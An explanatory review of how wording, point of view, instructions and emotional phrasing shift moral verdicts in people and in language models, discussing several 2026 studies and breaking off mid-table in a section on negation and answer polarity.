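# Framing Effects in the Moral Judgments of Language Models and Their Internal Causes

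## What is a framing effect in a moral judgment, and when is it a fault?

A framing effect in a moral judgment is a change in the verdict caused by a change in how a case is presented, when everything morally relevant about the case stays the same. Psychologists have documented such effects in people since the early 1980s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show them too. A model may approve of an act when it is described one way and condemn it when it is described another way. Researchers study how large these shifts are when the content of the case stays fixed, and what inside the model causes them.

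Answering both questions requires a way to tell a change of presentation from a change of substance. Four versions of a small office case show where this is difficult.

| Version | Text | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Ivo has shared an office with Marta for six years. Marta learns that he claimed £40 for a taxi ride he never took, and she tells their manager. Was it permissible for her to tell? | |
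| Logical reframing | The same story, ending: Was it wrong for her to tell? | "Yes" now means what "no" meant before |
| Narrative reframing | For six years Ivo shared an office with Marta. Then came the day she went to their manager about one taxi claim, £40, for a ride he never took. Was it permissible for her to tell? | Viewpoint and emphasis |
| Added context | The original story, plus: Marta knew that Ivo had already confessed to the manager and repaid the money. | The facts |

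A logical reframing rewords a question in a logically equivalent way but reverses the answer, so answering "yes" to both versions is a contradiction. How strict this test is depends on the moral word, though. In the study *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 short stories using one of four adjectives, and they were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Swapping "wrong" for "forbidden" therefore changes the question slightly, and a different answer doesn't prove inconsistency.

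Narrative reframing is looser. It is a retelling that changes the viewpoint, tone or emphasis and is meant to keep the facts, but it can change them by accident. The version in the table mentions "one taxi claim", which hints that there were no others, while the original left that open. A reader who judges Marta more harshly after the retelling may have responded to its tone or to a small, unintended new fact. Longer retellings have more places where such hints can appear.

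Added context is new information about the case, and it may rightly change the verdict. If Ivo has already confessed and paid, Marta's report achieves much less, and a good judge would take that into account. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give another example: a law-abiding person who would never smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might well do it for their own child. They rewrote a set of moral dilemmas to spell out the harm that breaking a rule would prevent, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or turn a stranger into a family member. They treat all three changes as morally relevant and distinguish them from changes of prompt format and paraphrase.

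That seems right for the family member. Vivid suffering is harder to classify. If a story already contains hostages, a phrase like "terrified screams" may tell readers little they could not have assumed, and then the rewrite looks more like a narrative reframing than like new evidence. A single sentence can both reframe the story and add evidence, so a result about "framing" is only as clear as the experimenters' control over what each version implies.

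### Framing effects in people

Most of this research began with an experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people in this group, 72% chose A. Another group read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

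A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D, yet only 22% of the second group chose C. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, because both programmes save 200 people on average. The fault is that most of the first group chose the certain programme and most of the second chose the gamble, when only the description differed.

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested whether wording changes people's answers to the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless somebody pulls a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People agreed more readily with pulling the lever when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one, although both groups knew that five would live and one would die. Petrinovich and O'Neill reported that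 wording and order could influence decisions but that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear". In one study, the order of the problems mattered when all of them involved a single kind of dilemma, but it had no major effect in two other series.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gives the best estimate of the overall size of the effect. It pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that each compared a positive description of a moral scenario (lives saved) with an equivalent negative one (lives lost). In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 64% of the time, compared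 with 50% if there were no effect.

That figure is probably too high. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with small effects, and a suspicious cluster of results right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Journals may have rejected null results, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until they reached significance. When the team added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the distribution symmetrical, the effect fell to d = 0.22, or about 56 times in 100 on the same scale. This correction is a guess about studies nobody has seen, but it still leaves a real effect, much smaller than the disease problem alone would suggest.

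### Do the human effects discredit moral intuitions?

Philosophers took an interest because many of them rely on moral intuitions, which are judgments that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Moral intuitionists maintain that at least some of these need no further support. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used framing effects to argue against this view. He argued, roughly, that an intuition needs independent confirmation if people form it in circumstances where intuitions are unreliable and they ought to know this. Intuitions are unreliable where they are subject to framing effects, as many moral intuitions are, and we ought to know that they are. He concluded that those intuitions need to be confirmed by inference from other beliefs.

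A framing effect can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer to the dilemma. Suppose someone judges that pulling the lever is wrong after reading the "kill" version, but would have judged it right after reading the "save" version. If the versions are morally equivalent, the two judgments cannot both be correct, so the process that produced them errs in at least one frame. Framing tests are attractive for language models for the same reason, since experimenters can find faults without first agreeing on a moral theory. However, the tests do not detect a wrong verdict that stays the same in every frame.

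Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but argues that framing makes an intuition unreliable only if the frame is likely enough to determine the verdict. She uses earlier experiments to estimate how likely that is. In one, a man lies about a car's defects in order to sell it, and participants judged whether this is worse when the buyer is his friend than when she is a stranger. When the stranger version came first, 88% said that lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference as the chance that the order decided a given participant's judgment, which leaves a 78% chance that it did not.

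Across the studies that found a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same under a different framing, with a range of 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief loses its justification when the believer should put the chance of error as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is enough for at least an initial, defeasible justification, though she admits that her intuition about this is not strong. She also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than these, because most of the experiments use strange dilemmas about which people have no settled opinion.

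The 80% figure has a few problems, one of which is arithmetical. McDonald and colleagues, whose team includes Sinnott-Armstrong, point out that the difference between two groups measures the net change in verdicts, not the chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's verdict. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of the other call an act right. Perhaps 20% of people would switch between the frames, all in the same direction, but the percentages would be the same if 35% switched in one direction and 15% in the other, and then half of all verdicts would depend on the frame. Demaree-Cotton's calculation assumes that nobody switches against the overall trend.

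Demaree-Cotton's sample also contains little evidence about wording. She left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley study because both asked people what to do or what they would prefer, not for a moral evaluation. Nearly all the remaining entries concern the order of the cases. The only entries that test wording replace "you" with a named stranger, such as "Jim", and she doubts that these pairs are morally equivalent, since readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities but nothing about Jim's. Her average is therefore evidence about order effects in people, and it would be a mistake to use it as a human baseline for rewordings given to a model.

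In the larger meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues instead count a choice made on behalf of others as a moral judgment. Of the 243 effect sizes they sorted by scenario, 207 come from the disease problem or a modified version of it. If Demaree-Cotton is right that such choices are not moral judgments, most of this evidence is about choosing rather than moral evaluation.

Giving the same person both versions avoids the arithmetic problem, but only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis did so. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect this way in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Human participants may remember their first answer and try to match it. An experimenter can prevent this with a language model by presenting each version in a fresh session,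 where the model has no memory of the other. The share of cases in which the model's judgment reverses is called the flip rate.

There is no agreed threshold for how much framing is too much. The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing effects touch only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and add that the effects would be a problem even if he were right about their size. The threshold plausibly depends on the stakes, since an error rate that is acceptable in a seminar would be alarming in a hospital. It also depends on how many frames are at work at once, as Demaree-Cotton points out in an objection to her own argument. Three independent frames, each with a 20% chance of deciding the verdict, would leave it unaffected only about half of the time (0.8 × 0.8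 × 0.8 = 0.51). Measures that count only reversals also miss framing's effect on how strongly people hold their verdicts, which Andow argues, in *Reliable but not home free?*, matters even when the verdicts don't change.

### When the choice of words is evidence

Demaree-Cotton doubts that swapping "you" for "Jim" leaves a case morally the same. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raise a broader doubt that applies even to logically equivalent frames. They give the example of a cup of water. "The cup is 1/4-full" and "the cup is 3/4-empty" are logically equivalent because they are true in exactly the same circumstances. But a listener also learns which sentence the speaker chose, and speakers don't choose at random.

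The formal argument is short. Let C be some background fact that matters to the listener, and suppose a speaker who has only two frames available, "A" and "B", is more likely to use "A" when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Since the speaker must use one or the other, "B" is then more likely when C is false. By Bayes' rule, hearing "A" raises the probability of C and hearing "B" lowers it, so

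P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A manager's choice to report a research team's "success rate" or its "failure rate" can be evidence about the team, even if the underlying rate is the same in both reports. In an invented example, the manager quotes a success rate for 80% of good teams and 40% of poor ones, and a failure rate for the rest. A listener who starts at even odds should put the chance that the team is good at 67% after hearing a success rate and at 25% after hearing a failure rate. The listener therefore makes no mistake in preferring a team described by its success rate.

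Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, conclude that a framing effect counts against someone's rationality only when the frames are information equivalent, and that logical equivalence is not enough. Frames are information equivalent when the speaker's choice between them supports no inference relevant to the decision. Sher and McKenzie have good evidence that many frames fail this test when they describe a single proportion, such as the team's success rate or beef that is "75% lean". In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, they call it an open question whether the same analysis applies to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem.

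Recent experiments support the idea that framing can work through comprehension. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave participants a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which implies that boys are the standard, and the other reversed the order. Among participants who did not cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% named boys as naturally more skilled after the first version and 35% after the second. Participants who did better on a separate test of inferring a speaker's beliefs from such sentences, which used invented groups, were more likely to show the effect. The experiments measured beliefs about ability, not moral judgments. They still show that an understandable inference can lead to a bad conclusion, because the participants who picked up the hint endorsed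 a stereotype that the report contradicted.

Whether wording should affect a moral verdict depends partly on what the speaker's choice of words could be evidence of. The manager knows things about the team that the listener doesn't. But in the trolley problem the listener already has every fact relevant to pulling the lever, so a speaker who writes "kill the one" reveals only their own disapproval. A listener who moves toward that speaker's view is deferring to them, and it is hard to see why deference should settle whether the act is right. Everyday cases fall between these two. Someone who describes a partner as "controlling" may have seen a great deal that they leave out of the story, so a listener could reasonably take the word seriously.

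Language models learn from text written by people, who choose their frames for reasons. A model could therefore have learned the regularities that Sher and McKenzie describe, and some of its shifts in judgment may reflect them. That would explain a shift but not always justify it. A shift is most clearly a fault when the prompt gives all the relevant facts, the wording adds no evidence about them, and the model's judgment still changes.

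### How a model turns a prompt into a verdict

To look for the cause of a shift, it helps to know how a model turns a prompt into an answer. The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors has 4,096 entries. The vector for a given token after a given layer is called the hidden state at that point. Each layer adds to the vector and passes the sum on, which is why researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream.

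Each layer has two kinds of component that add to the hidden state. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens into the current one. For each token, the head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, and each one's share is its attention weight. When the model processes the word "her" in "Was it wrong for her to tell?", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "Marta" and add information about Marta to the hidden state at "her". A feed-forward block works on one token at a time, transforming the hidden state there and adding the result back.

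After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token of the prompt into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, two of the logits matter most, and the difference between them is the verdict gap:

g = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

A model gives each token a probability in proportion to e raised to the power of its logit. When only "Yes" and "No" are in play, everything else cancels and the probability of "Yes" depends on the gap alone, through the logistic function:

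P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% probability of "Yes", a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same shift in the gap changes the probability more when the gap starts near 0. Suppose a retelling lowers the gap by exactly 1. If the model started at 0.4, the probability of "Yes" falls from 60% to 35% and the verdict flips. If it started at 4, the probability falls only from 98% to 95%, and the answer is still almost always "Yes". A flip rate therefore depends both on how much the wording shifts the gap and on how many cases were close to begin with. Measuring the verdict gap separates the two, and it also captures the changes in the strength of a judgment that concerned Andow. When the question itself is reversed, as in a logical reframing, the experimenter has to reverse the sign of one gap before comparing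 the two.

The gap is a limited measure. A model may refuse to answer, or it may first write a paragraph of reasoning, so that its final answer depends on that paragraph as well as on the prompt. The logits of many commercial models are also unavailable. In that case, researchers ask repeatedly and count the answers. Sauter and Schirmer took 60 samples per scenario, using three forms of the question and two orders of the options, with ten repetitions of each combination.

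The numbers inside the layers come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model only continues the text it receives. Instruction tuning trains it further, on example conversations and ratings of its answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model that responds to users' requests. Sensitivity to wording could arise at either stage.

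In the trolley case, the words "kill the one" appear in the middle of the prompt, while the model computes the verdict gap at the final token. Only attention heads move information from one token to another, so any influence those words have on the verdict must pass through attention heads. The heads may not be the source of the effect, however, because a feed-forward block could turn "kill" into something that counts against the act, either before a head moves the information or after it reaches the final token. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that intervene on the model's internal activity while it produces the verdict.

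## How far do verdicts move when the same events are told differently?

A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often verdicts change for other reasons. A language model can give different verdicts on two runs of exactly the same prompt, particularly when the case's verdict gap is near 0. An ordinary paraphrase that favours neither side will also change a few verdicts. If 10% of verdicts change after a retelling, only the excess over both of these baseline rates counts as an effect of the framing.

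### Everyday conflicts, retold

In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared how often models change their verdict when a story is retold with how often they change it when they judge the same text again. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. Four models judged every post by choosing one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in eleven ways. A verdict on a rewrite counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict over three runs on the original.

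Three of the rewrites made trivial changes, such as cutting a background sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Two others, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva call point-of-view changes, affected the verdicts much more.

| Model | Three runs on the original disagreed | Flips after a trivial edit | Flips after a point-of-view change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
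| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits change verdicts no more than noise does. This slightly understates the effect of the edits, because the noise column counts a post if any one of three runs differs, while the flip columns compare a single new answer with the usual one. GPT-4.1 flipped nearly twice as often after a trivial edit as expected from its noise figure, so even adding a remark about the weather probably changes some verdicts.

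The point-of-view effect is well above the noise, however the results are interpreted. Retelling a post from a different point of view changes a model's verdict nearly as often as switching to another company's model would. On average, two different models agreed about an original post 71% of the time.

It is less clear that point of view is responsible, because most of the effect appears without changing it. The original posts were in the first person. One of the two rewrites kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and it flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The other told the story neutrally in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3%.

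The answer labels also changed in both rewrites. With the original posts, the prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels as answers. With the rewrites, the labels used the phrase "at fault", and a person can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole. The six-point difference between the two rewrites is therefore a better guide to the effect of the third person, though it also includes the effect of switching to neutral language.

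Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, drawn from the whole set, and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. One reviewer found smaller unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, but their selections overlapped no more than chance would predict. In one published example, the narrator's "ex" becomes "their partner" in the third-person version of a dispute involving an old gaming chair, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. The audit rules out wholesale changes to the stories, but it is a weak test for small changes like this one.

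A flip between the five verdicts also doesn't always change whether the narrator is blamed. About 45% of the point-of-view flips left that unchanged, for example by moving from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is". The remaining flips, about 13% of all point-of-view judgments, did change it, more often towards blame (1,852) than away from it (1,254).

Flips were most common where the original verdict was close, as the logistic curve would suggest. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody flipped most often, and those that blamed only the other person flipped least. Rewrites were also more likely to flip a model's verdict on a post when its verdicts on that post varied over repeated runs, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

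The six remaining rewrites each inserted a sentence meant to push the verdict one way, and they flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Some of these sentences add evidence. If a narrator admits to having reacted like this before, for example, a harsher verdict may be correct. Others only state the narrator's opinion of their own conduct. In one post, a man wonders whether he should have nudged his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, self-defence of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, which counts against the simple theory that models side with whoever is talking to them.

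### The same post with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts fixed and changed the instructions. In their standard prompt, they asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. In one alternative they asked for the explanation first, and in another they moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate block of text that developers use to set up a chatbot, leaving only the post in the user's message. On 100 unmodified posts, the first alternative changed 22.8% of the standard verdicts and the second changed 22.5%. They call this dependence "moral scaffolding", meaning that the structure of the task partly determines who gets the blame.

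They also claim that these choices "dominate all other factors", including the retellings. The numbers don't support this for the two structured alternatives, because the samples differ. The team chose the 100 posts so that GPT-4.1's verdicts split evenly among the four ways of assigning blame. In the full collection, 56% of verdicts blamed only the other person, and those verdicts hardly ever flip. An evenly split sample contains far more fragile cases, so it would produce a higher flip rate under almost any change. The experiment does show that a large share of close verdicts depends on instructions that contain no moral information.

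A model's robustness to one change in presentation also appears to be a poor guide to its robustness to another. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's, but GPT-4.1's verdicts were steadier than Claude's when Gemini rewrote the posts.

The largest change came from removing the instructions. The models received only the post and replied however they liked, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies into the five verdicts. These verdicts differed from the standard ones 55% of the time, but much of that difference could be sorting error. On a set of test replies, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 68% of the time.

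The sorting was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. Across the larger set of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without a request for a verdict, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. People who paste an account of a quarrel into a chatbot are in roughly this situation, so forced-choice results may exaggerate how often they would be told they were wrong.

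Letting a model reason at length before answering made its verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts 67.8% of the time, and 69.2% of the time with extended thinking switched on. The figures were 58.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 61.3% for R1, the reasoning model built on it. Negated questions and reordered answer options also change the task, but they need separate tests because a model can keep the same judgment and still pick the wrong word for it.

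### Framings aimed at the model's first choice

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 24,070 two-option cases and included the comparison with ordinary paraphrase. *FRAGILE*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a benchmark with the same name, the same three kinds of framing and the same headline flip rate of 28.6%, so the two should count as one dataset rather than as a finding and its replication.

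Only 1,156 of the cases are moral dilemmas in the usual sense. The others are US Supreme Court cases, medical triage decisions and conflicts between social roles, such as a professional duty and a family one. The team first recorded which option a model preferred in the plain version and then tilted the presentation towards the other option. They did this in three ways:

- Value-tinted narration rewrites the scenario to draw attention to a value that favours the rejected option, such as security or personal freedom.
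- Temporal framing describes the rejected option in short-term language ("this week") and the preferred one in long-term language ("in the long run").
- Vivid narration turns the rejected option into an action scene and leaves the preferred one alone.

This makes the benchmark a stress test. Every framing pushes against the model's own first answer, whereas the point-of-view rewrites of the Reddit posts weren't aimed at any particular verdict. The 28.6% flip rate measures how often deliberate pressure changes the verdict, and accidental differences in wording would presumably change it less often. In the results, 28.6% is the rate for Llama 3.1 8B alone, with 21.9% for Mistral 7B and 32.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, although both abstracts suggest it is the average across models.

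Neutral paraphrases of the same cases flipped between 11% and 23% of verdicts, depending on the model and the set of cases, which is a lot given that each verdict was already the majority of ten answers. On average across six models, value-tinted narration flipped 21.3 percentage points more verdicts than paraphrasing did, and temporal framing flipped 8.6 points more. Vivid narration flipped no more than paraphrasing. Most of the headline number is therefore not specific to framing.

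The moral dilemmas look different from the benchmark as a whole. The table below gives each flip rate, with the rate for a neutral paraphrase in brackets.

| Cases and framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral dilemmas, value-tinted | 38.0% (14.3%) | 33.4% (12.4%) | 42.6% (13.1%) |
| Moral dilemmas, temporal | 11.5% (15.5%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 26.1% (13.3%) |
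| Moral dilemmas, vivid | 12.9% (12.7%) | 9.6% (8.8%) | 12.5% (9.2%) |
| Medical triage, temporal | 78.8% (42.2%) | 56.0% (12.5%) | 55.2% (23.5%) |

On moral dilemmas, value-tinted narration is the only framing that clearly flips verdicts more often than a paraphrase does in all three models. Temporal framing flips them less often than a paraphrase in two of the models. Its highest flip rates are in medical triage, where it is doubtful that the facts stayed the same. Triage means deciding who needs help soonest, so a model that prefers an option described as "right now" to one described as "months from now" may simply be doing triage.

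Value-tinted narration produces the largest effect, so it deserves the same scrutiny. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score how well each rewrite preserved the original facts, on a scale from 1 to 5. Temporal rewrites averaged 4.95, vivid ones 4.92, and value-tinted ones 4.44. A rewrite could still pass with one or two peripheral details altered.

A rewrite can get a perfect score and still change the content. In one published example with full marks, the original describes sacrificing a child to avert a disaster that "might extinguish" human civilisation. In the rewrite, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it". The original says that the sacrifice would definitely work, but not that the disaster is sure to come or that nothing else could stop it, and both matter when deciding whether to sacrifice a child. Another example with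 full marks, of temporal framing, changes money for a community's "immediate needs" into money for its "enduring needs", which is a different policy.

Slips like these probably don't explain the whole 21-point excess, because human raters also gave the value-tinted rewrites a good average score for preserving facts (4.51). But some of the excess is likely a reasonable response to new information. Restricting the analysis to rewrites with perfect scores wouldn't show how much, because the child example has a perfect score despite its slip.

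Hwang and colleagues also examined the models' computation at the decision token, the position from which the model produces its answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into word scores at every layer. Cases that flipped and cases that didn't looked alike through the early and middle layers and separated mainly in the last few. After temporal framing, the words that gained most in Mistral included "immediate" and "instantly". After vivid narration, those that gained most in Llama included "tie". After value-tinted narration, the logit lens produced mostly word fragments with no clear theme.

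Readings of this kind give at most a clue about where to look for a cause, so the conference abstract's claim that they confirm the framing governs the decision is too strong. When an answer flips, the scores for the two options have to differ by the last layer, so a late separation would appear whatever the cause. The word "immediate" may echo urgent language in the prompt without influencing the choice. "Tie" could appear simply because the prompt listed it as a permitted answer. Value-tinted narration, the one framing with a large effect on moral dilemmas, left the least readable trace.

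### A feeling added to the story

Longer rewrites can introduce accidental changes, so an experiment that adds only a word or two is useful. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used 4,678 short descriptions of contested behaviour from the same Reddit forum, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each, one with a positive feeling ("Feeling joy, I am buying…") and one with a negative one ("Feeling remorse, I am buying…"). Seven models rated every version from 1, a clear violation, to 7, entirely acceptable.

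Saim and Jiang ran a second test on 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, a woman says that she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two versions give a good reason, such as that it is their anniversary, and two give a bad one, such as that she cheated on him. They counted a group as reversed if, after they added a feeling, the bad reasons received a higher average rating than the good ones.

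| Model | Shift, positive feeling | Shift, negative feeling | Difference between the two | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 | 11% / 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 | 3% / 4% |
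| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 | 3% / 4% |

Saim and Jiang report that emotions reversed up to 20% of binary moral judgments in the second test. The 20% is the highest figure in the table and comes from one small model and one kind of emotion. It is a percentage of groups of four claims rather than of single verdicts. The figure for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash is 3% or 4%.

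In the first test, the original descriptions are often fragments ("buying a purebred puppy…"), and both emotional versions turn them into full sentences with "I" as the subject. That change alone might shift a rating, and the test had no version with an emotionally neutral opening to check this. The change in wording could help explain why two models rated behaviour as more acceptable after either kind of feeling. The difference between the positive and negative versions, which I calculated in the fourth column, mostly avoids the problem because both versions of a description usually share the same sentence pattern.

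 On that measure smaller models do tend to move more, and this holds within both the Llama and the Qwen family.

Whether these shifts are a fault depends on what the feelings convey. Saim and Jiang intended the feelings to be unconnected to the act, but one of their sentence patterns is "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive. On most accounts of moral responsibility, cutting off a teenager's internet access out of compassion is a different act from doing it out of anger. Remorse also suggests that the narrator recognises a wrong. The models as a group rated behaviour as more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse and often as less acceptable when the narrator felt relief, which is hard to explain as a crude reaction to pleasant and unpleasant words. These results are closer to an effect of added context than to pure framing.

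Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. The raters' average was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive feeling and 4.07 with a negative one, and the researchers conclude that people lack the models' systematic bias. Four raters can't establish that, particularly when one rated the negative versions 0.26 points lower than the originals and another rated them 0.85 higher. Each person also rated all three versions of a situation, so they could try to be consistent, while the models rated each version separately.

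### When the facts really do change

A model that never changed its verdict would pass every test so far, but it would be useless as a judge. For comparison, Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule, and added details that were meant to matter morally. In most of the models, adding explicit benefits, vivid suffering or a close relationship made the rule-breaking choice 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

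When 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma, their verdicts moved by amounts similar to the models': 12.2 points for a close relationship, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. Most models, however, responded most to explicit benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't reliably shift on the same dilemmas as people did, though correlations based on 20 dilemmas are rough.

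These 5 to 15 points can't be compared directly with the 24% of Reddit verdicts that flipped, so the two figures don't show that models respond more to style than to substance. An average shift in probability measures only net movement, while a flip rate includes every reversal, even random ones. The Reddit study allows a fairer comparison because the same models judged the same posts. There, a narrator's admission of repeated bad behaviour flipped 12.1% of verdicts, and the first-person rewrite, which was supposed to add nothing, flipped 21.3%. But only the rewrite came with new answer labels, which may account for some of the difference.

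Some studies use "framing" for changes to the facts of a case, which makes it harder to tell how far wording alone moves verdicts. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports framing effects in 5,000 invented workplace cases judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models were 12.0 points more likely to endorse a proposal when resources were scarce and 11.3 points less likely when the possible outcomes were severe. But scarcity and severity are facts about the case, so the models were responding to added context. The preprint compares its results to a 22-point effect that it attributes to Tversky and Kahneman, but their disease problem moved choices by 50 points without changing the facts.

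### Larger and newer models

The most recent models in the emotion experiment, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, both from 2025, were among the steadiest. That is encouraging, but GPT-5.1 also wrote the emotional versions it later rated, and a model may treat its own prose differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept Gemini 2.5 Flash off their panel of judges for this reason.

Other results make steady improvement seem less likely. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to added context than older ones, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek responded more. The added context was relevant, so a smaller response isn't necessarily progress.

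Larger models don't necessarily resist framing better, either. Hwang and colleagues report that their framings flipped 86.1% of verdicts in Llama 3.1 70B, three times the rate for the 8B version, though a gap that large may reflect some difference in how they ran the test. Of the two commercial models they tested, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdicts much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Value-laden narration had the largest effect on both models, and temporal framing flipped more than 60% of their verdicts on one set of triage cases.

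These experiments support only a loose prediction about models released in 2026. If the trend from the small models to GPT-5.1 continues, a single emotional phrase will probably change the best models' verdicts very little. That may not hold for full retellings. The evidence on those comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and even GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models that judged the Reddit posts, changed 17% of its verdicts.

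## Do negation, yes/no wording and answer order change the judgment or only the answer?

A model may answer "yes" both to "Was it permissible for her to tell?" and to "Was it wrong for her to tell?" The second wording may have led it to judge Marta more harshly, or "yes" may have been the more likely word both times. Counting contradictions doesn't distinguish these explanations. Experiments that vary the question, the answer words and their printed order separately can distinguish them better, and they suggest that the answer format causes much of the largest reported shifts in answers.

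### Putting opposite questions on one scale

To compare answers to opposite questions, an experimenter has to convert them into one quantity, such as support for the act. This is called polarity normalisation. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) applied it to 23 models and 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has done a job for a business that would be easy to break into at night. Each model read the story with one of four proposals and had to agree or disagree with it.

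| Proposal | "Agree" counts as | "Disagree" counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They should rob the store to pay for the surgery. | Support for the robbery | Opposition |
| They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery. | Opposition | Support for the robbery |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | Support for the robbery | Opposition |
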